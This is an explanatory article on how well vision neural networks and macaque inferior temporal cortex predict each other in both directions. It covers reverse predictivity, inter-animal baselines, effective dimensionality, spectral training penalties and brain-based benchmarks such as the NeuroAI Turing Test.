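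Muzellec started from this comparison in her talk "Can the Brain Predict the Model of the Brain?" (Dodaro, 2026, *CIAN Seminars*) at York's Centre for Integrative and Applied Neuroscience on 6 February 2026. In the abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, she describes one primate brain's ability to predict another as an intuitive benchmark for models. She argues that a model fully aligned with the brain should show a similar symmetry.

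The level of the scores in the monkey-to-monkey control is more informative than their symmetry. There is no general reason for one monkey's neurons to predict another's better than the reverse. Differences in the number or quality of the electrodes could produce a gap between two animals, but the two directions should come out about even over many pairs. If neurons explain a good share of the variance in another monkey's neurons but much less of the variance in a model's units, noise and the number of electrodes cannot fully explain the difference.

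*Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2025), a separate study by Kar and MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo, indicates what that level might be. Kar and DiCarlo compared recordings from eight macaques that had viewed the same 640 images, starting by matching single neurons across animals. Some neurons had nearly identical partners in another monkey, but the match was far from complete, so macaques do not all have copies of the same IT cortex.

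They then used linear regression to predict each neuron from many neurons in another animal. This explained about 60% of the variance, even after they extrapolated to allow for the limited number of recording sites. To interpret the figure, they built artificial populations from ResNet-50 activations that differed in known ways. Some were exact copies of one another, others were linear mixtures or nonlinear transformations, and some combined linear mixing with a nonlinear transformation. Kar and DiCarlo concluded that the neural populations of real monkeys differ in both linear and nonlinear ways.

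A perfect stand-in for a monkey would therefore score about 60% on a test of this kind, not 100%. Kostousov and colleagues measured 12%, so the shortfall is smaller than it would be against 100%, but still large. The two numbers come from different animals, images and corrections, so only the rough size of the difference is meaningful.

By the same standard, the best models predict a monkey's neurons almost as well as another monkey's neurons do. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* puts them at around 90% of the monkey-to-monkey level on a widely used set of IT recordings. The York result is interesting mainly because reverse predictivity reveals a difference between models and monkeys that forward predictivity now barely detects.

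Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, also arrived at two-way comparison, but by a different route. Brains differ from one another, so a model cannot match all of them neuron for neuron. The researchers therefore find the strictest set of mathematical mappings that still translates one animal's responses into another's as accurately as possible, and allow a model only those mappings. Because any animal in the population can be either the source or the target, a model must work in both roles to count as a member. The group includes Daniel Yamins, whose 2014 paper did much to establish forward predictivity.

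Simulations by Thobani and colleagues also give reason for caution about linear regression. They trained several copies of an AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They then recorded each copy's responses to 10,000 pictures and used ridge regression to predict one copy's responses from another's. The scores were only moderate in the intermediate layers, although networks with the same design and training might be expected to predict each other almost perfectly.

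The cause was the simple rule that each unit applies to its weighted sum before passing on the result. Before that step, the copies' responses were close to linear mixtures of one another at every layer. The rule distorted each copy's responses in a slightly different way, so a weighted sum of one copy's responses could no longer fully predict another's. When the researchers undid the rule, fitted the linear mapping and applied the rule again, the predictions improved substantially. A much more flexible method, a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, did little better.

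Some of the variance that neurons don't explain in a model's units may be of this sort. The monkey-to-monkey comparison partly accounts for it, because real neurons also have thresholds and other nonlinear responses, which lower the scores between animals too. But the comparison accounts for it fully only if a model's nonlinearities disturb the mapping about as much as a brain's do. One way to check is to use the toolkit's model-to-model option to measure how well a network predicts a retrained copy of itself. If the score were only 50%, for example, there would be no reason to expect a monkey's neurons to predict the network better.

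## Which model units the brain shares, and their link to behaviour

A model's reverse score is an average, so it doesn't show which units the neurons can predict. Muzellec and Kar therefore compared the units the neurons predicted best with those they predicted worst. They found that the best-predicted units were a better guide to how well people and monkeys recognise objects.

### Dividing the units

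Researchers sort the units by explained variance and choose cut-offs for the common and unique groups. In their conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar used the top 10% as the common units and the bottom 10% as the unique units, although they called them "best" and "worst". Kostousov and colleagues used 20% at each end when they tracked how the two groups changed under altered training. Neither percentage comes from a theory of the brain. The documentation on PyPI gives no cut-off, so users must choose their own.

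In a layer of 20,000 units, the 10% rule gives 2,000 common units and 2,000 unique ones, and leaves 16,000 in neither group. The 20% rule doubles the size of both groups. Larger groups cover more of the layer but include more middling units, which usually shrinks the difference between the common and unique groups.

A percentage cut-off also finds common and unique units in every model, however brain-like the model is. If all the units in a layer scored between 70% and 80%, the neurons would predict even the unique units well. If they all scored below 20%, most of the variance in the common units would be unexplained too. The labels show how a unit ranks within its own model, not how many brain-like units the model has. To count those, researchers would need a fixed threshold, such as half the score that one monkey's neurons typically reach in predicting another's.

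Muzellec and Kar also checked the unique units with CKA, and these had significantly lower values. But CKA and the regression used the same recordings, so a feature that the electrodes missed would look unique by either measure.

### Measuring behaviour one image at a time

To link units to behaviour, the researchers needed a measure of how hard each picture is to recognise, and Muzellec and colleagues describe the one the laboratory uses. Each picture appears in nine tasks, each with a different object as the wrong answer. The picture's score is the average percentage of correct choices across the nine tasks. For example, if people choose correctly on 70% of trials when a dog picture is paired with a bear, and on 95% in each of the other eight pairings, the picture scores about 92%.

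Overall accuracy would be too crude for this purpose. In one experiment in *MAPS*, people saw objects with the backgrounds removed and chose correctly 93% of the time, but their scores for individual pictures correlated at only 0.38 with those for the originals. When masks instead revealed the patches that had helped people most in earlier trials, accuracy was lower, at 83%, but the correlation rose to 0.56. People can therefore do well on altered pictures even if the ones they find difficult are not the ones they found difficult in their original form, and the same could be true of a model.

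The image-level scores of the York study's 80 human participants had a reliability of 0.89. By the noise-ceiling formula in *MAPS*, a model that perfectly matched the true human pattern would correlate with these scores at about 0.94.

The researchers also need a matching list of scores from the model's units. An earlier release of the software, also on PyPI, includes one notebook that extracts these scores from a model's activations and another that uses decoders to compute them from neural responses. A decoder is a simple classifier that learns to identify the object from a set of responses. If a group of units carries the information that people use, a decoder trained on those units should make more mistakes on the pictures that people find difficult.

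### Common units predict performance better

For the abstract, Muzellec and Kar combined these scores with the recordings from the two macaques' IT cortex. They found that the common units predicted both human and macaque performance more accurately than the unique units did.

They tested the difference with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to break any real link between group and performance. The test counts how often a difference at least as large as the observed one still appears, which was less than 5% of the time. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, so it could be statistically significant but small.

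The relationship held across object categories, so it is unlikely that one easy category, such as faces, produced it. Kar repeated the finding when the journal published the final article in 2026, telling York University that the parts of the models that align with the brain are better at predicting human behaviour.

Muzellec and Kar then ranked the monkeys' neurons by how well another monkey's neurons predicted them. The best-predicted neurons were again better at predicting human behaviour. The researchers suggest that monkeys and humans may share neural mechanisms. The features that recur from one monkey to another may also be the ones that matter most for recognising objects in both species.

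This result also makes it harder to conclude that the brain doesn't use a model's unique units. Some of a monkey's neurons are hard to predict from another monkey's, even though they are part of a brain. A low score can therefore reflect an individual difference, or a feature that few electrodes sampled. It can also reflect noise, since an unreliable recording is harder to predict and predicts behaviour less well. Noise cannot explain the result for the model's units, whose activations are exact, but it may explain some of the result for neurons.

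### Other explanations for the link

The common units' advantage in predicting behaviour is partly expected. If neurons predicted a group of units perfectly, a linear decoder of those units would also be a linear decoder of the neurons, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Kar's earlier work had shown that decoders of IT responses match monkeys' accuracy on most images, so units that closely follow IT cortex should predict behaviour fairly well.

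The unique units predicted people's performance less well than the shared units did. This is the more informative half of the result, because the unique units could have carried different information that predicted performance equally well.

Accuracy may be one reason the common units better predict which pictures people find hard. In *MAPS*, Muzellec and colleagues compared 11 networks and found that the more accurate ones also had more human-like scores on individual pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The same might be true of groups of units within one network. If the common units carry more information about which object is present, a decoder using them will make fewer mistakes and may look more human for that reason alone. Researchers could check this by selecting common and unique units whose decoders are equally accurate, then testing whether the common units still predict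 human difficulty better.

The tasks are another possible reason. Most of these networks learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A unit that helps to tell a collie from a sheepdog is of little use in telling a dog from a car. A unit that responds to bicycle wheels would stay near zero for almost all of the York pictures, so comparing it with neurons or behaviour would probably reveal little about its role. Poorly predicted units may therefore carry information that isn't needed for the ten-object tasks. Some of it might matter to human vision in other settings, such as judging a material or finding a way through a room.

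A study in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025), a page of abstracts from a conference session where Muzellec and Kar also spoke, makes this concern more serious. Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University compared more than 1,200 networks with human fMRI recordings. How cleanly a network separates groups of images, which earlier work had linked to learning from a few examples, predicted its match to the brain better than its recognition accuracy did. Conwell and Bonner argue that the ventral stream may supply features for recognition more than it performs recognition itself. If so, a few dozen choices between ten objects use only a fraction of what IT cortex provides.

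The comparison shows that, within these models, the units that match IT cortex more closely are also the better guide to performance on these tasks. Muzellec and Kar conclude in their abstract that human-like object recognition in a model requires representational symmetry with the brain, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The 11 networks in *MAPS* became more human-like as they became more accurate, although nobody had trained them to be symmetrical with a brain.

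### What removing units would add

Decoding shows what information a group of units contains, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers could test this directly by removing the unique units from a working network, fixing each at its average activation, and repeating the recognition tasks. For comparison, they would also have to remove equally large groups of randomly chosen units, because losing 2,000 units of any kind might impair recognition.

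If removing the unique units changed nothing, they would not be necessary for these tasks. If accuracy fell but the remaining errors became more human-like, that would be good evidence that the network had been using a strategy that people do not use. If accuracy fell and the errors became less human-like, the unique units would be contributing to human-like recognition even though the recorded neurons cannot predict them. The existing comparison between common and unique units does not distinguish these cases.

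The result would also depend on the classifier. Keeping the network's original final layer would test how much the network as trained relies on the removed units. Training a new classifier on the remaining units would test whether they contain enough information to make up for the loss. Repeating the removal on all 1,000 ImageNet categories would show whether units that are dispensable for recognising ten objects matter for other categories.

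*MAPS* applies a similar logic to pixels instead of units by masking parts of pictures. Masking is a real intervention because it changes each system's input, but it cannot show which units or neurons produce the effect. Muzellec and colleagues write that causal tests in the brain remain to be done, and suggest inactivating the relevant regions of IT cortex or disrupting them with light. Experimenters have already shown by inactivating parts of IT cortex that object recognition depends on it. The harder step is to target the neurons that match a model's common units and compare the effects with those of removing the units from the model.

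### Features that many models share

Another way to find a model's important features is to look for those it shares with other models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) did this for 162 networks, then tested whether the shared features matched the brain. The study used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Its ranking of features did not depend on neural recordings, so it is a useful comparison with the York study.

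The researchers did not compare individual units, since two networks can divide the same information among their units differently. For each network, they measured how similar its responses were to every pair of photographs, using the layer just before the output. They then approximated the resulting table of similarities, S, as

S ≈ WWᵀ

W has one row per photograph and 50 columns, and none of its entries are negative. Each column is a "dimension", and its entries show how strongly each photograph expresses it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. Two photographs count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions.

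To see how widely a dimension was shared, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of another to make the overall match as close as possible. They measured each match by the squared cosine of the angle between the two dimensions' columns, which is 1 when the columns are proportional and 0 when they have no photographs in common. They corrected the result for chance and averaged it over the other 161 networks to get each dimension's universality score. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single network agreed at only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of the practical maximum.

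Networks with more universal dimensions predicted IT cortex better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. The IT recordings came from about 300 reliable sites in two macaques. The correlation with human judgements was similar, at 0.76. For these judgements, people picked the odd one out of three objects, which tests perceived similarity rather than recognition.

Mahner and colleagues also made the comparison within each network, splitting its 50 dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal. The universal half predicted IT responses significantly better. It also agreed with people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, against 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The gap is modest, but it puts the universal half about twice as far above chance as the other half.

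Accuracy is a less likely explanation for the link in this study, because universality had almost no relationship with accuracy among the 101 networks with an ImageNet score. The networks' size and broad type of architecture didn't explain the link either. Category information was a more plausible explanation, because the universal dimensions tended to group photographs by kind of object. When Mahner and colleagues adjusted for this tendency statistically, universality's correlation with IT prediction barely changed, at 0.76, but its correlation with human judgements fell to 0.58. The adjustment applied only to each network's average and didn't remove category structure from the responses. The researchers also tried to measure universality within single categories, but 12 photographs per category were too few.

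The less universal dimensions were also harder to understand. Human raters found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions with low universality, compared with 4% of those with high universality. Yet removing a model-specific dimension from the approximation distorted the network's table of similarities as much, on average, as removing a universal one. Features that a network does not share with others therefore matter to how it represents objects. The analysis did not test whether the network needs them to classify pictures.

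Dimensions shared among models thus tend to predict IT cortex, but this doesn't mean the brain shares them. Mahner and colleagues predicted neurons from the models' dimensions and did not test whether neurons predict those dimensions. They also note that their collection favours networks built for tasks people find useful. Some dimensions may therefore recur because engineers train networks for similar purposes.

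Mahner and colleagues did study one kind of intervention, comparing nine networks before and after additional training that brought them closer to human similarity judgements. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and its average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices rose from 48% to 58%, and the correlation between predicted and recorded IT responses rose from 0.35 to 0.40. The training used no neural recordings, so the better match to IT cortex was a by-product of aligning the networks with human judgements. But the training changed whole networks, so the comparison cannot show that the universal dimensions caused the improvement.

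## Why the asymmetry arises and whether training can reduce it

One likely reason for the low reverse scores is that models respond to pictures in more varied ways than a few hundred recorded sites can. Neuroscientists measure this variety as effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions along which a set of responses varies. Engineers can change it during training to test whether it affects the scores.

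### Counting directions

The principal components of a table of responses are its main directions of variation, and the variances along them, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, form its spectrum. Simply counting the directions is a poor summary, because a direction with a trace of variance counts as much as a dominant one. The usual measure of effective dimensionality is instead the participation ratio:

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

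Suppose two sets of responses each have four directions and a total variance of 20. In the first, the variances are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so the ratio of the squared total variance to the sum of the squared variances is 400 / 100, or 4. In the second, the variances are 17, 1, 1 and 1, so the ratio is 400 / 292, or about 1.4. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, recommends this ratio because it is graded, running from 1 when one direction has all the variance to the number of directions when the variance is spread equally.

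The ratio is easy to calculate but hard to compare between a brain and a model. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the plain estimate comes out too low when there are few images or few neurons. Under simplifying assumptions,

1 / measured ≈ 1 / images + 1 / neurons + 1 / true

Suppose that IT cortex and a model layer both have a true effective dimensionality of 100. With 1,320 images, the estimate would be about 70 for IT cortex, sampled at 288 sites, and about 93 for the layer, sampled at 20,000 units. The model would appear to have more dimensions than IT cortex only because the researchers had measured more units than sites. Noise in the recordings also distorts the estimate by adding variance. Chun and colleagues offer a correction for both problems, and their corrected estimates stayed nearly constant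 when they dropped sites or images from several datasets, including one from macaque IT cortex.

### Why a richer model scores lower in reverse

Because reverse predictions are weighted sums of the neural responses, they can't vary along more directions than the responses do. If the responses vary along only two directions, the neurons can explain no more than the variance along the model's two largest. For the first spectrum above, that limit is 10 out of 20, or 50%. For the second it is 18 out of 20, or 90%. (These shares equal the average explained variance per unit if all the units vary by the same amount.)

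The same arithmetic applies to the York recordings, which cover 288 sites. If a layer spread its variance evenly over 1,000 directions, those sites could explain at most 29% of it, even if they were noise-free and matched the layer as well as possible. Real layers spread their variance unevenly, so the actual limit depends on how much of it lies in each direction.

The neurons' own spectrum matters too. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, analysed the error of a ridge regression one direction at a time. The error from direction i is proportional to

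Wᵢ / (pλᵢ + κ)²

Here λᵢ is the predictors' variance along direction i, Wᵢ is the share of the target's variance along that direction, and p is the number of images used for fitting. The constant κ depends on the ridge penalty and the whole spectrum. If pλᵢ is nine times κ, direction i contributes 1% of the error it would if the predictors did not vary along it. If pλᵢ equals κ, it contributes 25%.

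Canatar and colleagues applied this formula in the forward direction, where its predictions matched the measured errors for IT cortex almost perfectly across 516 layers of 32 networks. In the reverse direction, the neurons become the predictors, and the formula implies that they will predict a unit poorly if its activity lies along directions in which the neurons vary only slightly. IT cortex might carry the unit's feature, but too weakly for a regression on about a thousand images to detect.

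The formula also shows that dimensionality cannot be the whole explanation. Two models with identical spectra can have very different scores if one varies along the same directions as the neurons and the other does not. Canatar and colleagues separated the two influences by combining the spectrum of a network's first layer with the alignment of its last, and vice versa. For IT cortex, the last layer's alignment lowered the error. Trained networks also predicted neurons better than untrained ones because they were better aligned.

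Extra dimensions, however, raise the forward score. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) measured the effective dimensionality of 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks. They then tested how well each layer predicted 168 IT sites in macaques that had viewed 3,200 images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the neurons better, even among layers at the same depth with the same number of units. The pattern also appeared in human fMRI data and in a comparison that fitted no weights, so it is not just a by-product of flexible regression.

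Elmoznino and Bonner attribute high-dimensional models' better predictions of neurons partly to chance. A model with a single dimension can predict neurons only if that dimension happens to be the right one, while a model with hundreds is likely to include some that the brain uses, and the regression can ignore the rest. In their simulations, high-dimensional models should have this advantage even if the brain's own responses are low-dimensional. The dimensions that the regression ignores in the forward test lower the reverse score.

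However, an earlier preprint by Conwell, Prince and colleagues found no relationship between effective dimensionality and prediction across a more varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that some design choices, such as how a network normalises its activations, change its spectrum without changing what it has learned. They advise against comparing effective dimensionality across very different architectures, so it is a doubtful explanation for why a Vision Transformer and AlexNet, for example, have different reverse scores.

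### Larger models and more tasks

Muzellec described such a trade-off in her February 2026 talk. According to both *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* and Dodaro's report of the talk, increasing a model's capacity or optimising it further for a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity. Neither gives the size of these changes.

Dimensionality is a plausible reason for the trade-off. A larger network has room for more features, and Elmoznino and Bonner found that trained networks had higher effective dimensionality than untrained ones. Kostousov and colleagues credit the York study with linking effective dimensionality to alignment in both directions. But a larger network could score lower for other reasons, such as more copies of units that the neurons already predicted poorly. The claim about single-task training also needs care, because among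 the best image classifiers, forward scores stop rising with accuracy and may fall.

Muzellec's proposed remedy is to train models on several tasks that matter for behaviour, which she said could improve both scores. The evidence comes from *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals* (Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kar's laboratory that Muzellec co-wrote. It used two tasks, recognising objects and predicting memorability, which is the tendency of some pictures to be remembered better than others by most people. Memorability is a sensible choice because the overall strength of activity in IT cortex was already known to predict it.

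An earlier conference paper from the laboratory, *Constraining vision models to predict image memorability yields significant gains* (Ahuja, Ziaee and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the forward direction. It compares several networks trained on LaMem, a collection of pictures with memorability scores, with the usual ImageNet networks. The two groups explained largely different parts of the variance in IT responses. A ResNet-50 trained on both tasks explained more of the variance than networks trained on either alone, but only in the early part of the response, 70 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

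The 2025 paper by Ziaee and colleagues added the reverse direction and reports that models trained for memorability had fewer units unlike the brain's. Models trained on both memorability and recognition predicted human memorability better than models trained on memorability alone, and they still matched people's recognition performance.

The number of dimensions alone does not explain this result. Ziaee and colleagues conclude that memorability and recognition depend on partly separate dimensions of IT activity, so one might expect learning both to add dimensions to a model. If the reverse score still rises, either the neurons must share the added dimensions, or training must have displaced others that they do not share. The choice of tasks would then matter more than their number. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, and a second task with no connection to IT cortex would be a useful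 comparison.

The asymmetry is unlikely to come from recording monkeys that had no task. Many public datasets come from animals that only looked at pictures, while the models were trained to recognise objects. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques both when they only looked and when they had to recognise objects, with 155 and 109 reliable sites and the same 1,320 images, and compared the recordings with 38 networks. Forward predictivity was modestly but significantly higher when the monkeys only looked, but reverse predictivity barely differed between the conditions (p = 0.577).

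For both measures, the drop from passive viewing to the active task was larger in responses between 170 and 200 milliseconds than between 70 and 100. Fide and colleagues link this to recurrent processing, the sideways and backward signalling that most standard models lack. Averaging over the whole response could hide this part of the mismatch.

### Changing a network's spectrum

Kostousov and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried to reduce the asymmetry directly by changing a network's spectrum during training. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a standard contrastive learning method, and added a penalty to the objective based on how quickly the variance in a late layer fell from one principal component to the next.

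In many networks the variances roughly follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ 1 / i^α

where i is the component's rank and α is the spectral exponent. A larger exponent means a steeper fall. With α = 0.5, the tenth component has about a third of the variance of the first. With α = 1 it has a tenth, and with α = 1.5 about a thirtieth. For an exact power law over 40 components, the effective dimensionality would be about 30, 11 and 4 respectively, so fairly small changes in the exponent can remove most of a layer's effective dimensions.

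For each batch of training images, the researchers calculated the layer's first 40 components. They plotted variance against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line, and estimated α from the slope between components 5 and 15. The penalty was

s × |α − target|

with s setting its strength. It took effect after the first 10 of 200 passes through the training images. The first target was about 1, a value that earlier work had reported for visual cortex, and they then tried others above the ordinary network's own exponent. The neural recordings played no part in the training.

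The IT recordings were the ones Elmoznino and Bonner had used. The researchers grouped the trained networks by the exponent they actually reached, because a weak penalty did not always bring a network to its target. At a penalty strength of 3, reverse predictivity rose from 12% in the ordinary network to 29% in the group with the steepest spectra (α between 1.2 and 1.6). Bidirectional predictivity, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%. Effective dimensionality fell as the exponent increased.

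Reverse predictivity rose across the layer's units, but it rose most among the common units, which reached 45%, and much less among the unique units. Networks that had the penalty but kept roughly the ordinary network's exponent had lower reverse predictivity than the ordinary network. Adding the penalty did not help by itself, and the improvement appeared only as the spectrum became steeper, which strengthens the case that the spectrum itself mattered.

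### How much forward predictivity was lost

Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss of forward predictivity as modest. Their other figures suggest that it was larger than that. If B is bidirectional predictivity and R is the reverse score, the harmonic-mean formula can be rearranged to give the forward score:

F = BR / (2R − B)

For the steepest group, this is 31 × 29 / (58 − 31), or about 33%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary network. By this calculation, the network lost nearly half its forward predictivity.

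| | Reverse | Bidirectional | Implied forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12% | about 20% | about 60% |
| Steepest spectra | 29% | 31% | about 33% |

If the formula applies exactly, the steepest group's score must be between about 32% and 35%. The loss would then be about a fifth even if the ordinary network's forward score was only 44%, the lowest that rounding allows.

Averaging across networks makes the steepest group's forward score of 33% somewhat uncertain. The harmonic mean of two averages is never lower than the average of the separate harmonic means, so if the published percentages are group means, the true score would be somewhat above 33%. The correction is small unless the networks differed greatly. If the percentages are medians, the true score could be above or below 33%.

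Kostousov and colleagues also found that forward predictivity fell to 37% when they used only the common units in the steepest group. These units make up a fifth of the layer, so the whole layer's score may differ, but 37% is much closer to 33% than to 60%.

On the central estimates, the gap between the two directions shrank from 48 percentage points to 4, with 17 of those 44 points coming from the rise in the reverse score and 27 from the fall in the forward score. Kostousov and colleagues attribute the smaller gap mainly to the gain in reverse predictivity. That could still be right if the ordinary network's forward score was near the bottom of its possible range, but the rounded figures suggest that the fall in the forward score contributed more.

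### More brain-like or only simpler

Removing features from a model can raise its reverse score, whether or not the brain uses those features. The invented model from earlier has features a, b, c and d and a bidirectional score of 67%. Suppose the neurons respond to a + b and a − b. If the model loses c and d, which the neurons don't respond to, all three scores become 100%. If it also loses b, the reverse score stays at 100%, but the forward score drops to 50%. The bidirectional score then returns to 67%, the same as the original model's, even though the model has lost half of what the neurons respond to.

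The Toronto networks seem to lie between these cases. Their bidirectional score rose, so the gain in reverse predictivity outweighed the loss in forward predictivity. But if they had lost only features the brain doesn't share, their forward score should not have fallen.

The reverse score also kept rising after the exponent had passed 1. If the benefit came from matching the brain's geometry, the score should peak near the brain's exponent. Kostousov and colleagues conclude that matching the cortical value is not enough to maximise alignment. Another possible explanation is that steeper spectra raise the score whether or not they resemble the brain's, because a few recorded sites can more easily predict a layer with few effective dimensions. The comparison with cortex is imprecise, since the exponent of about 1 came from recordings in mice, and macaque IT cortex may have a steeper spectrum.

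Researchers could separate the two possibilities by taking the ordinary network, keeping only its largest principal components, and rescaling them to match the spectrum of the specially trained network, without any retraining. If the reverse score rose as much as it did in the specially trained network, the gain would come from simplification alone. If the specially trained network still scored higher, its remaining features would have moved closer to those of the neurons.

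Kostousov and colleagues caution that their result comes from one architecture, one training method, one layer and one set of recordings. The exponent describes only part of a layer's geometry, and the penalty may have changed other things too. Forward predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the exponent, so some of the loss may be avoidable. They suggest penalties that adapt or change during training. They did not report whether the altered networks became worse at recognising objects.

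That drawback could be considerable when a network has to recognize categories it wasn't trained on. Elmoznino and Bonner tested their networks on 50 kinds of object that none of them had seen in training. For each kind, they averaged a network's responses to 50 pictures, then assigned new pictures to the nearest average. Networks with higher effective dimensionality did substantially better. People and other animals also learn new categories from few examples, so a network that lost this ability would be less like a primate in a way that neither predictivity score measures.

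Whether a brain-like model should have fewer dimensions depends on how many IT cortex has, which Elmoznino and Bonner stress they cannot determine from their results. They suggest using high-dimensional models to create images that differ in as many independent ways as possible, then recording the brain's responses. If the dimensionality of the responses kept rising with that of the images, the low reverse scores would be due more to the limited recordings and image sets. If it levelled off well below the models' dimensionality, there would be a stronger case for using training to remove the extra dimensions.

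## Other tests that use brains as the standard

Training can raise a network's reverse score, but researchers need to know what a second brain would score to judge how close the network is to a real one. The York comparison between monkeys provides one such reference. Other groups have built tests around comparisons between brains. These tests and reverse predictivity each detect some mismatches that the other misses.

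### A pass mark taken from real brains

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, by Feather and colleagues, states the shared principle in general terms. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its behaviour can be told apart from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires that a model's internal responses be indistinguishable from a brain's, allowing for the ordinary differences between individual brains.

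To run the test, researchers choose a measure of similarity and calculate two sets of scores. One set compares each animal with every other animal, and the other compares the model with each animal. The researchers then use a statistical test to check whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. The model passes if they find no significant difference and its scores are not systematically worse.

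With few animals, the first condition is too easy to meet. Two monkeys give two monkey-to-monkey scores, one in each direction, and two scores for the model. Even if both of the model's scores were lower, randomly dividing the four numbers into two pairs would produce that result one time in six, far more often than the usual 5% threshold. Only the second condition can then fail a model, so the size of the gap matters more than whether the model passes. The standard also becomes easier to meet as the animals differ more from one another.

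The principle can be applied with different measures, and Feather and colleagues point out that each creates a different version of the test. Reverse predictivity could be one such measure, and the York comparison of monkeys with models comes close to that version. Most researchers have used forward predictivity, and on that measure the best models are near the monkey-to-monkey level for IT cortex. But in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, another monkey's neurons predict responses far better than the best models do. Models also fall clearly short of the person-to-person level for human responses to sound, at least under representational similarity analysis.

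Some neuroscientists prefer to judge a model by whether its parts work like neurons. Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses, are more realistic in this sense than the networks in the York study. But Feather and colleagues note that spiking networks often predict neural responses and behaviour less well, and that the standard of biological realism doesn't define how close to the brain a model must be.

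The test also has a behavioural half, which reverse predictivity lacks. A model of a whole organism must make the same choices as the organism, so superhuman performance counts against it because it distinguishes the model from the organism. A model of a single brain area, however, can be good without behaving like a person. The York researchers measured behaviour to compare groups of units but did not include it in the score. If researchers run the neural half of the test with forward predictivity, though, it misses a model's surplus units, which reverse predictivity would expose.

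### Letting the animals decide the mapping

Any version of the test based on prediction needs a rule for translating one system's responses into another's. One-to-one matching, which pairs every unit with a neuron, is very strict. It is also unrealistic, since even the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. Linear regression is looser, but it may be loose enough to match systems that work differently.

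Thobani and colleagues allow a model only the strictest set of mappings that works between real animals, which they call the inter-animal transform class. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's mappings. For example, one-to-one matching is stricter than linear regression because every one-to-one matching is a linear mapping, but most linear mappings are not one-to-one.

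Nobody can search through every possible set of mappings, so the researchers compared familiar methods. A good method should find the same brain area alike in different animals while keeping different areas apart. They measured this with a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and those of the same area in other animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. A strict method, under which even matching areas look rather different, might give a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, for a score of 0.22. A flexible method, under which all areas look similar, might give a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for a score of 0.5. A method of intermediate strictness might give a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for a score of 0.75. The strictest method is therefore not necessarily the best at telling areas apart, contrary to what some researchers had assumed.

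The first animal data came from probes that recorded neurons in six brain areas of 31 mice as they passively viewed 118 visual stimuli. The researchers averaged the responses over 50 trials, then predicted each mouse's responses from the pooled responses of the others. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons but allows for populations of different sizes, predicted worst. Linear regression did substantially better, and a version that also allowed for neurons' nonlinear responses did better still. The absolute scores mean little because 118 stimuli are few for fitting such mappings, but the methods ranked in the same order as in simulated networks.

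Next, Thobani and colleagues compared the mice with four networks, to see how far apart each method would place the networks. The four were two versions of AlexNet, a ResNet, and the older convolutional network VGG-16. The stricter methods separated the networks more when predicting the mouse neurons from the networks, and the more flexible methods separated them more when predicting the networks from the mice. Averaged over both directions, the methods were about equal. Someone who tested only the first direction, which is the usual one, would have concluded that the stricter methods were better at telling models apart.

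The human data showed this more clearly. They were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas, taken from the public Natural Scenes Dataset. Ordinary ridge regression predicted one person's responses from another's as well as any other method. Allowing for nonlinear responses did not noticeably help, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show them.

The researchers used the scans to revisit whether topographic networks respond more like the brain than other networks do. In visual cortex, neurons with similar preferences tend to lie near one another. A topographic network learns under a spatial constraint that encourages the same arrangement among its units, and a number called α sets the strength of the constraint. Earlier work had found that a network with α = 0.25 best reproduced the layout of visual cortex. Forward regression gave similar scores to networks with and without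 the constraint, so it could not show whether this network's responses were also more brain-like. One-to-one matching favoured the topographic network but gave every network a low score.

Predicting the networks' units from the brain showed large differences between the networks, and those with α of 0.25 or 0.5 scored as the most brain-like. When Thobani and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with two that used transformers, they similarly found that regression in both directions showed larger differences between the networks than soft matching did.

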